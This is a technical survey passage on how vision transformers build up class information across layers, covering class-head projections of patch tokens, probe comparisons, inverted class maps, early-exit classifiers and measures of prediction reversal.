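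The third column shows that nearly every image has at least one patch token that ranks the correct class first. In ViT-B/32 this holds for 95.58% of images, while the model classifies only 81.71% correctly, so at least three-quarters of its misclassified images must contain such a token. Vilas and colleagues infer that misclassified images retain information about the correct class. Randomly initialised models did significantly worse on the same measure. This doesn't mean the model could easily have found the right answer, because picking out the correct token when several of the 49 disagree requires the label.

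Mean identifiability rose over the blocks in all seven models, for both class and patch tokens. The patch tokens varied more. In ViT-B/32, tokens for patches covering the labelled object reached high scores in earlier blocks than tokens for patches covering its surroundings, though both groups scored highly in the deeper blocks.

### Where the patch tokens get the class

Vilas and colleagues tested the source of this information in ViT-B/32. They first zeroed every attention weight from one patch token to another, and the identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. They conclude that patch tokens can't develop readable class information in isolation.

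This is plausible, since a 32-pixel square of fur or sky rarely identifies one of 1,000 classes. But the rate fell to chance even though information could still move between patches indirectly, because each patch token could attend to the class token, which could attend to every patch. Perhaps the class token passes little back to the patches. Removing so much attention may also have disrupted the whole network, in which case the low rate is weaker evidence that patches need context.

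Cutting the attention between the patch tokens and the class token did not change the rate, so the high rates can't come from patch tokens copying class information already computed in the class token. The patch tokens build up this information among themselves, and the class token gathers it from them.

Vilas and colleagues then used the object annotations to remove patches from the input, after the model had added the position vectors.

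| Patch tokens measured | All patches present | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Surroundings | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Object patches are easier to identify when the model also receives the surrounding patches. When the object is removed, 38.68% of the surrounding tokens still rank the correct class first. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the class prototypes include typical context. Earlier work similarly found that convolutional networks could recognise a class from background pixels alone. Some of the effect may instead come from the missing positions, which leave a rough outline of the object, or from patches at the object's edge, which may count as background while still showing part of it.

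If each rate is an average over all patches in its group, the overall rate of 60.73% and the two group rates together imply that about 29% of the patches show the object. About two-thirds of the tokens that rank the correct class first would then lie outside the object. Attention has evidently spread class information well beyond the patches that show the object.

### What attention and MLP steps write

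The head can also read the model's weights. Leaving out offsets, one can write an MLP step as a sum over its hidden units:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \mathrm{GELU}(x \cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The dot product of the token with the vector $k_j$, called a key, measures how strongly some pattern is present. In response, the unit adds the value vector $v_j$ to the token. Vilas and colleagues took this account from work on language models, where researchers describe such key-value pairs as memories.

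Multiplying a value vector by $E$ gives a fixed list of class scores, which shows which classes the unit promotes when its key matches. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one value vector most strongly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another promotes four kinds of spider or harvestman and a spider's web. One in ViT-B/16 promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster, but also catamaran. Vilas and colleagues found these examples by inspecting layers with strong class directions, so the examples don't show how common such units are.

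An attention step has value vectors too, but the strength of each one depends on other tokens. For token $i$, the coefficient of unit $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \sum_n A_{in}\,(x_n \cdot k_j)$$

where $A_{in}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $n$ in the head that contains the unit. A token of grass can therefore receive an update towards "dog" because a token elsewhere in the image matches the key. An MLP can't do this.

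To compare attention with the MLPs, Vilas and colleagues found the value vector in each layer that best matches each class prototype. In the deeper blocks, these matches were closer than in randomly initialised models, and they peaked higher in the MLPs than in attention. They also counted how often the value vectors paired with a token's five most active keys had the correct class among their top five. In early blocks, this happened more often in attention than in the MLPs. Attention also reached a higher peak, in the last blocks, while the MLPs peaked in the penultimate ones. Vilas and colleagues conclude that MLPs make strong class updates late in the network, while attention makes weaker updates earlier and to more tokens.

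It makes sense that the MLP peak is in block 11, because in a 12-block model that block contains the last MLP whose changes to the patch tokens can still reach the class token. The residual stream's top class also matched the MLP's most often in block 11 and attention's most often in block 12. In ViT-L/16, the MLP peak was closer to the last block. In the GAP model, the final MLP had the most influence, as expected.

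In the earlier blocks, the stream's top-ranked class usually matched neither step's output, which suggests that the stream combined the two outputs. The outputs of the penultimate MLPs were easier to trace to individual units. In 50–70% of cases, their top-ranked class was also the top-ranked class of one of their five most active value vectors. Except in the CIFAR-100 model, more than 70% of attention outputs were mixtures whose top-ranked class matched none of their five most active value vectors. The GAP model did not follow most of these patterns, possibly because it distributes each class over many value vectors.

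One of Vilas and colleagues' measures is harder to interpret. They counted how often the output of an attention or MLP step gave the correct class a higher logit than the step's input did. MLPs scored below chance except around the penultimate blocks. But the model adds the output to the input, so an MLP can raise the correct class's logit and still fail this test. If the input gives the class a logit of 5 and the MLP output gives it 2, their sum gives it 7, but this counts as a failure. The measure depends on the size of the update as well as on which classes it favours, so a low score doesn't show that the early MLPs work against the correct class.

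In every variant except GAP, the key-value matches in the penultimate MLPs are more common for images the model classifies correctly than for those it misclassifies. This correlation fits the account, but clear photographs could produce both strong matches and correct answers. Showing that the model depends on particular value vectors would require an experiment that disables them.

### Probe scores and important tokens

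Vilas and colleagues argue that the class head is better than linear probes for studying how a model classifies. A probe can succeed by using features that don't affect the model's prediction, whereas the head measures alignment with the directions that determine that prediction.

Vilas and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 by training a separate probe for each of the 50 tokens in each of the 12 blocks, 600 probes in total. They used ten images per class, as Raghu and colleagues had done. In some inner layers, the probes were more accurate than the model's class head. They then scored each token by how well the probe identified the correct class from it, removed tokens in order of their scores, and measured the model's accuracy after each removal. The probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

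Vilas and colleagues calculated the comparison scores differently. At each block, they projected the class token through the class head, calculated the loss for the correct class, and measured how that loss would change if the class token attended slightly more to each patch. A patch is important by this score if more attention to it would move the class token towards the correct class. They summed the results over blocks and attention heads to get one score per patch.

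These scores predicted patch importance. Removing up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Averaged over all removal steps, accuracy was 83.63% when the least important patches were removed first and 41.28% when the most important were removed first. An established method for explaining transformer predictions did slightly better in both orders, with 84.54% and 39.29%.

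This comparison doesn't isolate the difference between a probe and the class head. The successful score uses a gradient, which measures how the class token's reading responds to attention, while the probe score measures only whether the class is present in a patch token. A fairer test would rank the patches by their identifiability scores through the head, or compute the same gradient through a probe. The head's scores might well fail too, since they are high for many background patches in deep blocks. The model can also lose 60% of its patches without harm, so a patch can contain the class perfectly and still be dispensable because many others contain it too.

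The last block shows this problem most clearly. The head finds the correct class in 60.73% of ViT-B/32's final patch tokens, but these tokens have no effect on the model's answer because the class token never attends to them. Finding a class through the head is therefore no better evidence that the model uses it than a successful probe is. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives the same warning about language models and adds that information the model relies on may never appear as the top-ranked output.

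That second possibility could explain why the probes did better in some inner layers, if the logit lens fails in the middle layers of ViTs as it does in language models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes these failures in language models as well documented. In that case, the probe is better for testing whether a layer contains class information, and the head is better for testing whether that information is already in its final form.

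Vilas and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. The projection needs only one pass over the images being studied, without training images or fitting, so it is useful for a first look at a model or when labelled images are scarce.

### Why probes found so little in single patches

The results for patch tokens seem to conflict with those of Raghu and colleagues, whose probes on single patch tokens reached only 6–10% accuracy in the last layer of a class-token model. Both groups used a ViT-B/32, and their measures are comparable, because the probes' average accuracy over all positions is also the share of tokens for which the correct class ranks first. But the training and the readouts differed.

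| | Raghu and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training data | JFT-300M | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Readout | new probe for each position | the model's class head |
| Readout learned from | patch tokens at that position | final class token |
| Labelled images per class | 10 | about 1,280 |
| Last-layer result, class-token ViT-B/32 | 6–10% | 60.73% |
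| Last-layer result, GAP model | 57–58% | 52.09% |

The GAP results almost agree, although Vilas and colleagues' GAP model has smaller patches. Ten labelled images per class were evidently enough to read the class from a single token in Raghu and colleagues' GAP model, so the small number of labels can't fully explain the 6–10% in their class-token model. The patch tokens must also have differed in how clearly they separated the classes.

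Labels still matter more when the class is mixed with local detail, as it was in the class-token model. Some of a probe's ten examples may show only background at the probe's position. The class head was trained on about 128 times as many images, and on a token that summarises the whole image, so its directions are much less affected by the contents of any one patch.

Fine-tuning probably made the patch tokens more readable. It trained the earlier blocks to produce patch tokens that give the class token evidence about the same 1,000 classes that Vilas and colleagues later tested. The last block also uses the same weights to process patch tokens as it does to write the class into the class token, which could make its patch outputs resemble class tokens even though no training signal reaches those outputs. Raghu and colleagues' model had the same architecture but learned the labels of JFT-300M.

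The two findings are therefore compatible, but it is unknown how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning and how much from the readout. One could measure this by applying both a 10-shot probe and a fully trained probe to the same patch tokens, before and after fine-tuning.

### Class maps that resemble a segmentation

Applying the head to every patch also produces a map of the image. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post by Joseph in collaboration with Neel Nanda, does this for a ViT with 49 patches and shows each patch's top class as an emoji. In a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the head labeled most patches over the cat as a cat and most patches over the toilet as a toilet. Joseph calls this an emergent segmentation because the model was trained only to give one class for the whole image.

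The map also changes with depth. The head classified the cat as a dog when applied before block 9, and as a cat only when applied before block 10. Joseph interprets this as the network recognising an animal first and the species later. Readings from earlier layers were poor. In the discussion below the post, Joseph accepts that the layers may not share a coordinate system, so the readings could be misleading, and suggests repeating them with the tuned lens.

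The head can also output only its 1,000 classes. It labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel, and a group of children as "abaya", a type of robe. Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "bird" or "goldfinch", and most of these are not among the classes. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that class labels are too narrow to describe what a ViT represents. They instead use an image generator to turn the activations back into pictures. In a 48-block CLIP model, pictures made from the residual stream began to resemble the input around layer 30.

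Joseph's examples show that some patch tokens contain information about the object at their own position, but not that the model separates objects from background in general. The cat photo is a favourable case because the toilet is also an ImageNet class, so there is a correct class for the patches around the cat too. But in Vilas and colleagues' results for ViT-B/32, the labelled object's class still ranks first for more than half of the patches outside the object, which would be an error in a segmentation.

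*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) gives a better idea of how reliable these maps are. Using images with object masks, the researchers applied the head to patch tokens in 25 ViT classifiers and compared the correct class's average logit inside the object with its average outside, for each image. They usually read the penultimate layer, because the final patch tokens of most of these models play no part in training, but the last layer gave similar results.

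In an ordinary ViT-B/32, the object had the higher average in 97.5% of images. Many background patches also decode to the class, but the test compares only averages. Nineteen of the 25 models passed Schaffer and colleagues' threshold of two-thirds of images. In four others, the background usually scored higher. The object scored higher in only 14.4% of images for a ViT-B/32 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss. For DeiT-S/16, a small ViT trained on ImageNet alone, the figure was 1.4%. Both models classified about 90% of the images correctly.

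Schaffer and colleagues tested whether differences in the lengths of the token vectors caused the inversion, but the maps stayed inverted when they compared only directions. The maps were also inverted for every CLIP-style model they tested. These models have no class head, so the researchers compared each patch with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

An inverted map does no harm to the model's predictions because the class token receives patch information through attention, not through the class head. Attention first multiplies each patch token by a learned value matrix. If an object patch scores 2 for "dog" and the matrix multiplies that score by 1, the class token receives 2. It also receives 2 if the patch scores −2 and the matrix multiplies that score by −1. The model's answer is the same, but the class head gives the patch scores of opposite sign. A linear probe would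 work equally well in both cases, since it can learn either sign.

Schaffer and colleagues proved a version of this for a toy transformer with one attention block. The model can compute the best possible classifier, with identical logits, whether its patch map is the right way round, inverted or almost flat. Training on the toy model's output therefore can't favour one map over another. The toy model doesn't explain why most real classifiers have maps that are the right way round. In experiments with small 12-layer ViTs on artificial images, the strength of the background noise had the largest influence on the kind of map, but training runs that differed only in random seed sometimes produced different kinds.

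Schaffer and colleagues found that maps were the right way round in over 97% of images for every type of model Vilas and colleagues used (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL). Vilas and colleagues' results for patch tokens may not hold for ViTs trained differently. Even within one model, the map can depend on the subject of the image. In the penultimate layer of a large DINOv2 model, the map was inverted for animals, while for other objects the head hardly distinguished object from background.

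## Classifiers trained to answer before the last layer

Early exits avoid one weakness of the class-head projection, because each exit's classifier is trained on its own layer. However, most published exit accuracies don't measure how early a ViT recognises an object, either because the exit's classifier does much of the processing itself or because training has changed the layers to suit the exits.

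### Heads, losses and thresholds

An early-exit model contains an ordinary ViT, called the backbone. Designers pick a few of its blocks, often at regular intervals, and attach a classifier, called an exit head, to the output of each.

Bakhtiarnia, Zhang and Iosifidis (2021), in *Multi-Exit Vision Transformer for Dynamic Inference*, describe three ways to train such a model. End-to-end training updates the backbone and the heads together by minimising a weighted sum of losses:

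$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} + \sum_{b \in B} \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ is the loss of the last classifier, $B$ is the set of blocks with exits, and $\lambda_b$ is the weight on the loss of the exit at block $b$. Training on each exit's loss changes all the blocks before that exit. The tokens from block 3 therefore have to work for both its own exit and block 4, and the best tokens for one may not be the best for the other.

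One can instead freeze the backbone and train each head separately. The final classifier's accuracy then doesn't change, and the exits can't affect one another. Layer-wise training is a compromise that trains the blocks up to the first exit, freezes them, trains the blocks up to the next exit, and so on. In Bakhtiarnia and colleagues' experiments, it didn't work well on ViTs. Retraining the first blocks changed their output, so the pretrained weights of the later blocks no longer suited it, and other starting weights didn't give high accuracy either.

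Most early-exit models use the confidence threshold as their stopping rule. Some use entropy instead, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. PABEE, first developed for language models, stops when several exits in a row give the same prediction. Engineers can change the threshold after training, so one model can run at many speeds.

The heads cost something too. Let $u_\ell$ be the share of images that reach block $\ell$, $c_\ell$ the cost of running that block, and $k_b$ the cost of the head at block $b$. The average cost per image is

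$$C = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_\ell\, c_\ell + \sum_{b \in B} u_b\, k_b$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a 12-block model with exits after blocks 3, 6 and 9 and a threshold of 0.80 processes a photo of a fox.

| Exit after block | Top class | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | dog | 0.48 | continue |
| 6 | fox | 0.67 | continue |
| 9 | fox | 0.91 | stop and answer "fox" |

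The model skips blocks 10 to 12. With a threshold of 0.60 it would have stopped at block 6 with the same answer, and with 0.40 it would have stopped at block 3 and answered "dog". Stopping early can also help by avoiding what researchers call overthinking, where a later layer changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

If each head takes half as much computation as a block, this image uses the equivalent of 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 blocks. Skipping three of the 12 blocks would save 25% of the computation, but the heads reduce the saving to 12.5%. An image that never reaches the threshold uses the equivalent of 13.5 blocks, more than in the ordinary model. The exits save computation overall only if enough images stop early to offset the computation added by the heads.

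### Seven heads on one backbone

Bakhtiarnia and colleagues tested seven designs of exit head. The simplest, MLP-EE, uses only the class token. Three others arrange the patch tokens in a grid and apply a convolution, which combines neighbouring patches. One of these ignores the class token, one adds it to every patch token, and one appends it to every patch token. ViT-EE runs another transformer block. MLP-Mixer-EE and ResMLP-EE also combine information from all the patches, but with fixed learned weights that require less computation than attention. Every head ends in the same three-layer classifier.

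The researchers used a pretrained ViT-B/16 as the backbone and trained it further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They also attached exits to a ViT that counts people in crowds. The table gives the CIFAR-100 accuracies, in per cent, for three-exit models trained end to end. The final classifier's loss had twice the weight of each exit's.

| Head | Block 3 | Block 6 | Block 9 | Final |
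|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-EE | 61.00 | 79.83 | 84.42 | 86.46 |
| CNN-Ignore-EE | 65.08 | 79.35 | 84.74 | 86.32 |
| CNN-Add-EE | 62.66 | 78.86 | 85.11 | 87.01 |
| CNN-Project-EE | 64.26 | 78.63 | 84.47 | 86.19 |
| ViT-EE | 74.73 | 84.31 | 87.43 | 87.88 |
| MLP-Mixer-EE | 66.24 | 81.84 | 86.68 | 87.29 |
| ResMLP-EE | 70.45 | 82.61 | 87.36 | 87.85 |

Every design becomes more accurate with depth, but accuracy at block 3 depends heavily on the head. ViT-EE beats MLP-EE by almost 14 points at block 3 and by only 3 points at block 9. An extra round of attention helps most when the class token has gathered little from the patches, which fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the token gathers much of its information late.

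Adding the exits lowered the backbone's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 91.24% to the 86–88% shown in the table. Even a single exit at block 6 lowered it to between 85.90% and 89.44%, depending on the head. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 98.31% to about 96–97%.

The exits also affect one another. An MLP-EE head at block 6 scored 81.12% when it was the only exit and 79.83% when there were others at blocks 3 and 9. For CNN-Ignore-EE, the extra exits raised the score at block 6 from 77.97% to 79.35%. The block and head design are the same in each pair, so these scores can't measure a fixed property of block 6 in the original ViT.

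Bakhtiarnia and colleagues also trained every kind of head at every block of a frozen backbone. MLP-EE did poorly in the early blocks and caught up in the later ones. The convolutional heads did best in the first few blocks, and the best of them was usually the one that did not use the class token. In the last six positions on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, the more elaborate heads hardly differed in performance.

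With the backbone frozen, a later exit was sometimes less accurate than an earlier one. Bakhtiarnia and colleagues attribute this to a difference from convolutional networks, where later layers draw on more of the image than earlier ones. A ViT can combine information from distant patches starting in its first block, so its later blocks lack that advantage. This explains why accuracy needn't rise with depth, but not why it would fall. Where two exits differ only slightly in accuracy, chance variation between training runs could also reverse their order.

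### The gap at layer 5

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LGViT*, start from the failure of plain exits. In a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a plain classifier "decreases by 21.8% and 4.0%" at layers 5 and 10, compared with the final classifier. They don't specify whether these are percentage points. Their ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 90.8%, so the two readings are close:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
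|---|---|---|
| If the drops are percentage points | 69.0% | 86.8% |
| If the drops are relative | 71.0% | 87.2% |

Percentage points are more likely, because the same paper describes a fall from 90.8% to 89.1% as a 1.7% drop. The paper doesn't state whether the backbone was frozen for this comparison.

Xu and colleagues blame two weaknesses. Plain heads on shallow layers lack good enough features, and plain heads on deep layers don't focus on the parts that identify the object, such as a bird's eye and beak. The evidence for the second weakness is fairly thin, consisting of attention maps for example images.

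LGViT uses a different type of head in each half of the network. Exits in the first half have a convolutional head, which combines each patch with its neighbours, then averages the patches and adds the class token. The shallowest exits combine patches over a wider area. Exits in the second half have an attention head. To save computation, this head first merges small squares of neighbouring patches, then runs self-attention on the merged tokens, averages them and adds the class token.

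The first of two training stages trains the backbone and the final classifier, with a schedule meant to minimise interference from the exits. In the second, the backbone stays frozen and the heads learn by self-distillation, in which one part of a model is trained to match another. Some heads are trained to match the last layer's features. Within each half, the earlier heads are also trained to match the deepest head of the same type, which itself learns from both the final classifier's predictions and the labels.

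Xu and colleagues measured each part's contribution on CIFAR-100. Speed-up here means the total number of layers divided by the average number used per image.

| Heads | Two-stage training | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 87.3% | 1.56× |
| Plain | yes | 88.2% | 1.57× |
| Attention in the second half only | yes | 88.3% | 1.71× |
| Convolution, then attention | yes | 88.5% | 1.87× |

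The two-stage training provides most of the gain in accuracy, while the special heads mainly let images exit at earlier layers. These accuracies were measured on the whole system, with each image stopping at its own exit, so they don't show how much of the 21.8-point gap at layer 5 the new heads close.

A system with a weak exit can still lose little accuracy, because only the images that the exit classifies confidently stop there. For illustration, suppose that a classifier with 69% accuracy is right on 95% of the images it is confident about, and that these make up 40% of the total. It is then right on only about 52% of the others, but those continue to later layers, so the exit adds few errors. Images also stop at different layers in LGViT, so its 88.5% is the accuracy of the whole system rather than of any particular layer.

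The saving also depends on how it is measured. LGViT runs 1.87 times fewer layers than the full ViT-B/16 but performs only 1.73 times fewer multiplications, because its heads add some of their own. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the time per image fell from 6.49 to 5.03 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.29 times. One competing early-exit method took 6.70 milliseconds, longer than the full model, although it performed about a third fewer operations. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) argues that claims of such savings need evidence about the depth, operations, latency or throughput of the running model, in addition to its accuracy.

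### Accuracy and savings in 2026

More recent measurements cast doubt on some of the savings reported earlier. Fang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers*, evaluated ViT-EE and LGViT on ImageNet with several backbones. Swin, the third backbone below, restricts attention to local windows and merges patches as the network gets deeper.

| Backbone | Exits | Average exit layer | Operations compared with full model | Accuracy |
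|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | none | 12 | 100% | 83.10% |
| DeiT-B | ViT-EE | 8.15 | 109% | 80.51% |
| DeiT-B | LGViT | 7.18 | 104% | 81.70% |
| ViT-L | none | 24 | 100% | 85.30% |
| ViT-L | ViT-EE | 16.01 | 69% | 82.86% |
| ViT-L | LGViT | 12.52 | 54% | 82.02% |
| Swin | none | 24 | 100% | 83.50% |
| Swin | ViT-EE | 18.23 | 97% | 83.68% |
| Swin | LGViT | 14.20 | 79% | 82.70% |

On DeiT-B, both early-exit models skip about a third or more of the layers but perform more operations than the full model. Xu and colleagues reported a 36% saving for LGViT on the same backbone, with nearly the same accuracy and average depth. The results therefore differ because of how computation is counted, most likely in the heads. The savings on ViT-L are much larger, perhaps because its four heads add little computation to its 24 large blocks, but accuracy still falls by 2 to 3 points.

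Fang and colleagues' system, MAQEE, combines early exits with quantisation, which stores and multiplies numbers at lower precision. With a ViT-B backbone, it reaches 79.41% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.10% for the full model. It processes 2.26 times as many images per second on an RTX 5090, partly because of the lower precision.

Quantisation makes the stopping rule less stable, because small errors can move the confidence across the threshold. Fang and colleagues lowered the precision of one block at a time, which changed 49% of the stopping decisions where the confidence was within 0.02 of the threshold and 26% of the rest.

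Unfamiliar images are a bigger problem for the rule. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, a ViT-B with 4-bit numbers was 38.34% accurate at full depth. With exits and thresholds chosen on ordinary ImageNet photos, accuracy fell to 15.16%. The model still stopped after fewer than nine blocks on average, although its early answers were much less reliable than on ordinary photos. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy to 31.07% but moved the average exit to block 10.85.

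*ProgResViT* (Hojjat, Haberer and Landsiedel, 2026) achieves the best recent balance of accuracy and computation, though it has no exits at middle layers. It first runs a small image through a narrow version of all 12 blocks. If the entropy of the prediction is too high, it runs all 12 blocks again at full width on a larger image, reusing the tokens from the first round.

The standard ProgResViT reaches 82.21% accuracy on ImageNet when every image goes through both rounds. When confident images stop after the first round, accuracy is 82.18% and computation falls by 28.7%. For a larger version also trained using a stronger model, stopping early lowers accuracy from 84.90% to 84.87% and reduces computation by 31.1%. These savings are relative to running both rounds on every image, not to an ordinary ViT. In Hojjat and colleagues' comparison, ProgResViT gave the best results at high accuracy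 among many adaptive models, including LGViT and ViT-EE.

ProgResViT was also used to test the confidence rule. The first round alone is right on 73.23% of images. When only the half with the less confident predictions continued to the second round, overall accuracy was 81.90%, 0.3 points below the maximum. Hojjat and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which images the second round would correct. It gained at most 0.21 points over entropy, so a simple measure of confidence finds most of the images that benefit from a second round.

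*RAViT* (2026) also begins with a reduced image, on a much smaller scale. On CIFAR-10 it cut computation by 28% with no loss of accuracy, or by 44% with a loss of 1.7 points. The first round of ProgResViT is a complete pass through a small network, so its accuracy doesn't show how early the class appears inside a ViT.

### Exits as evidence about an ordinary ViT

A head with its own attention or convolution performs computation that the layer below it has not done. In Bakhtiarnia and colleagues' tests, running the model as far as an exit at block 6 took 16% more computation with ViT-EE than with MLP-EE, which is about the computation of one more block. A ViT-EE exit at block 3 is therefore close to a four-block transformer. In the extreme case, a complete ViT attached as the "head" to the raw patches would get full accuracy at block 0, because the patches contain the information, but the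 head would do all the recognising.

Xu and colleagues used CKA to compare a ViT that had convolutional exits with a ResNet. The layers with those exits closely resembled the lower half of the ResNet and differed from the corresponding layers in a ViT with plain exits. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage of the convolutional head, and it may well be one. But it also means that the exit's accuracy depends on features that an ordinary ViT doesn't compute at that depth.

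Joint training makes the figures harder to interpret even when the head is simple. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) show this in *Tracing Representation Progression*, where they add no new heads but apply the model's final classifier after every layer and minimise the average of the losses. After they fine-tuned DeiT-S on CIFAR-10 this way, the shallow layers were more similar to the last one than after standard training, and the final classifier was more accurate when applied to them. The architecture, starting weights and images were the same in both cases, so the training objective must have changed the layers.

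As with Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT, class information may form in earlier layers, or it may only be easier for the final classifier to use. Fitting new linear probes to both versions of DeiT-S would help separate these explanations. Either way, the early accuracy of a jointly trained model shows what a ViT can learn to do by a given layer, but an ordinary ViT may not do the same.

An early exit's performance is evidence about the original model only if the backbone is frozen and the head is simple, and even MLP-EE is more powerful than a linear probe. On the crowd-counting task, some late exits on the frozen backbone made smaller errors than the model's final output. Bakhtiarnia and colleagues attribute this to the exits' classifier, which has three layers where the backbone's has one. The smaller errors therefore don't show that the last blocks made the count less accurate.

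The most informative frozen result is that MLP-EE, which reads only the class token, has poor accuracy in early blocks and gradually improves. This suggests that the class becomes easier to read from that token with depth. The convolutional heads succeed in the first few blocks, which shows that the patch tokens there already hold useful evidence, but that evidence needs further processing before it identifies the class.

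LGViT's plain heads with two-stage training come close to the same standard. They reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with images passing through an average of about 7.6 of the 12 layers, compared with 90.8% for the full model. So a plain classifier can find the right class for many of these images well before the last layer. However, the exits may have influenced the backbone somewhat during the first stage of training, and the heads learned partly by imitating the last layer. An ordinary linear probe on an unmodified ViT avoids both problems.

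## Whether a correct early prediction survives to the output

An ordinary ViT runs every layer on every image, so a correct prediction at a middle layer can become wrong by the final layer. An early-exit model that stops at a confident prediction skips the later layers that might have changed it. A plot of accuracy by layer doesn't show how often correct predictions are lost, because it shows only the net change. If a layer corrects the predictions for 100 images and makes 90 correct predictions wrong, the number of correct predictions rises by ten, the same as if it had corrected ten and made none wrong.

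### Measures of revision

Let $\hat{y}_\ell$ be the top-ranked class at layer $\ell$, $y$ the correct class, and $L$ the last layer. Two measures describe a single image:

$$f = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_\ell = y\} \qquad s = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

The first-correct layer $f$ is the earliest layer at which the correct class ranks first. It is undefined for images that no layer classifies correctly. Every image has a settling layer $s$, after which the top class no longer changes, but that class can be wrong.

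Two more measures compare layers $a$ and $b$ over a whole set of images. The gain $G$ is the share of images that are wrong at $a$ and right at $b$, and the loss $R$ is the share that are right at $a$ and wrong at $b$. The change in accuracy is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{acc}_a = G - R$$

In this invented example, a six-layer model classifies five images.

| Correct class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | First correct | Settled |
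|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | fox | cat | cat | cat | cat | 3 | 3 |
| dog | dog | cat | fox | dog | fox | dog | 1 | 6 |
| fox | cat | fox | dog | dog | fox | fox | 2 | 5 |
| owl | cat | hawk | owl | owl | owl | hawk | 3 | 6 |
| bus | truck | van | van | van | van | van | never | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | | |

Accuracy never falls, even though predictions change from wrong to right six times and from right to wrong four times between neighbouring layers. From layer 4 to layer 6, accuracy stays at 60% because the fox prediction becomes correct and the owl prediction becomes wrong, so $G$ and $R$ are both 20%. The average first-correct layer is 2.25, excluding the bus. The average settling layer, which includes the bus, is 4.4.

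There are also two common ways to summarise the losses. One is the share of all images for which the model loses a correct prediction at some layer, which here is three of five (dog, fox and owl), or 60%. The other is the share of final errors for which an earlier layer gave the correct answer, which here is one of two (the owl), or 50%. Published figures use both measures, and they aren't interchangeable.

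### Overthinking in convolutional networks

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six simple classifiers to each of four convolutional networks. They say a network "overthinks" an image when one of these internal classifiers classifies it correctly. Overthinking is wasteful because the remaining layers do unnecessary work, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

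Their main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained the internal classifiers on the frozen network. The network misclassified 41% of the test images, and at least one internal classifier was right on 39% of those errors, or 16% of all test images. Counting an image as correct if any classifier, including the final one, gets it right raises accuracy from 59% to 75%.

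Kaya and colleagues attribute 50% of misclassifications to the destructive effect in their abstract, but "up to" 50% in the body of the paper. Counting an image as correct if any classifier in the network got it right raised accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. If these gains are averages over the four networks, they equal about half of the errors on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and a third on Tiny ImageNet, which puts 50% close to the top of the range.

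Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up confusing details. In one photo, the first classifier used a banana's general shape to identify it correctly, while the final classifier relied on its exposed top and predicted "ice cream". But the correct predictions that the networks later lost had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so many of them may have been near-ties that a small change could reverse.

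A backdoored VGG-16 provides much clearer evidence of a real loss. It was trained to label an image "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final one 12%. Near-ties can't explain such a steep fall, so the later layers must have replaced class information that was easy to read at the fourth classifier.

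*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often MSDNet, a convolutional network designed for early exits, classifies an image correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one, even if it gets the image right again afterwards. On CIFAR-100, this happened for about 30% of test images, although overall accuracy rose at every exit. For about 25%, the probability of the correct class dropped by at least 0.5. Multiplying together the predictions of all the exits so far, with negative logits set to zero, reduced the share of images that lost a correct answer to about 13%.

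Jazbec and colleagues also tested a chain of transformers that each divide the image into a different number of patches, so a reversal between its exits isn't a reversal between the layers of one ViT.

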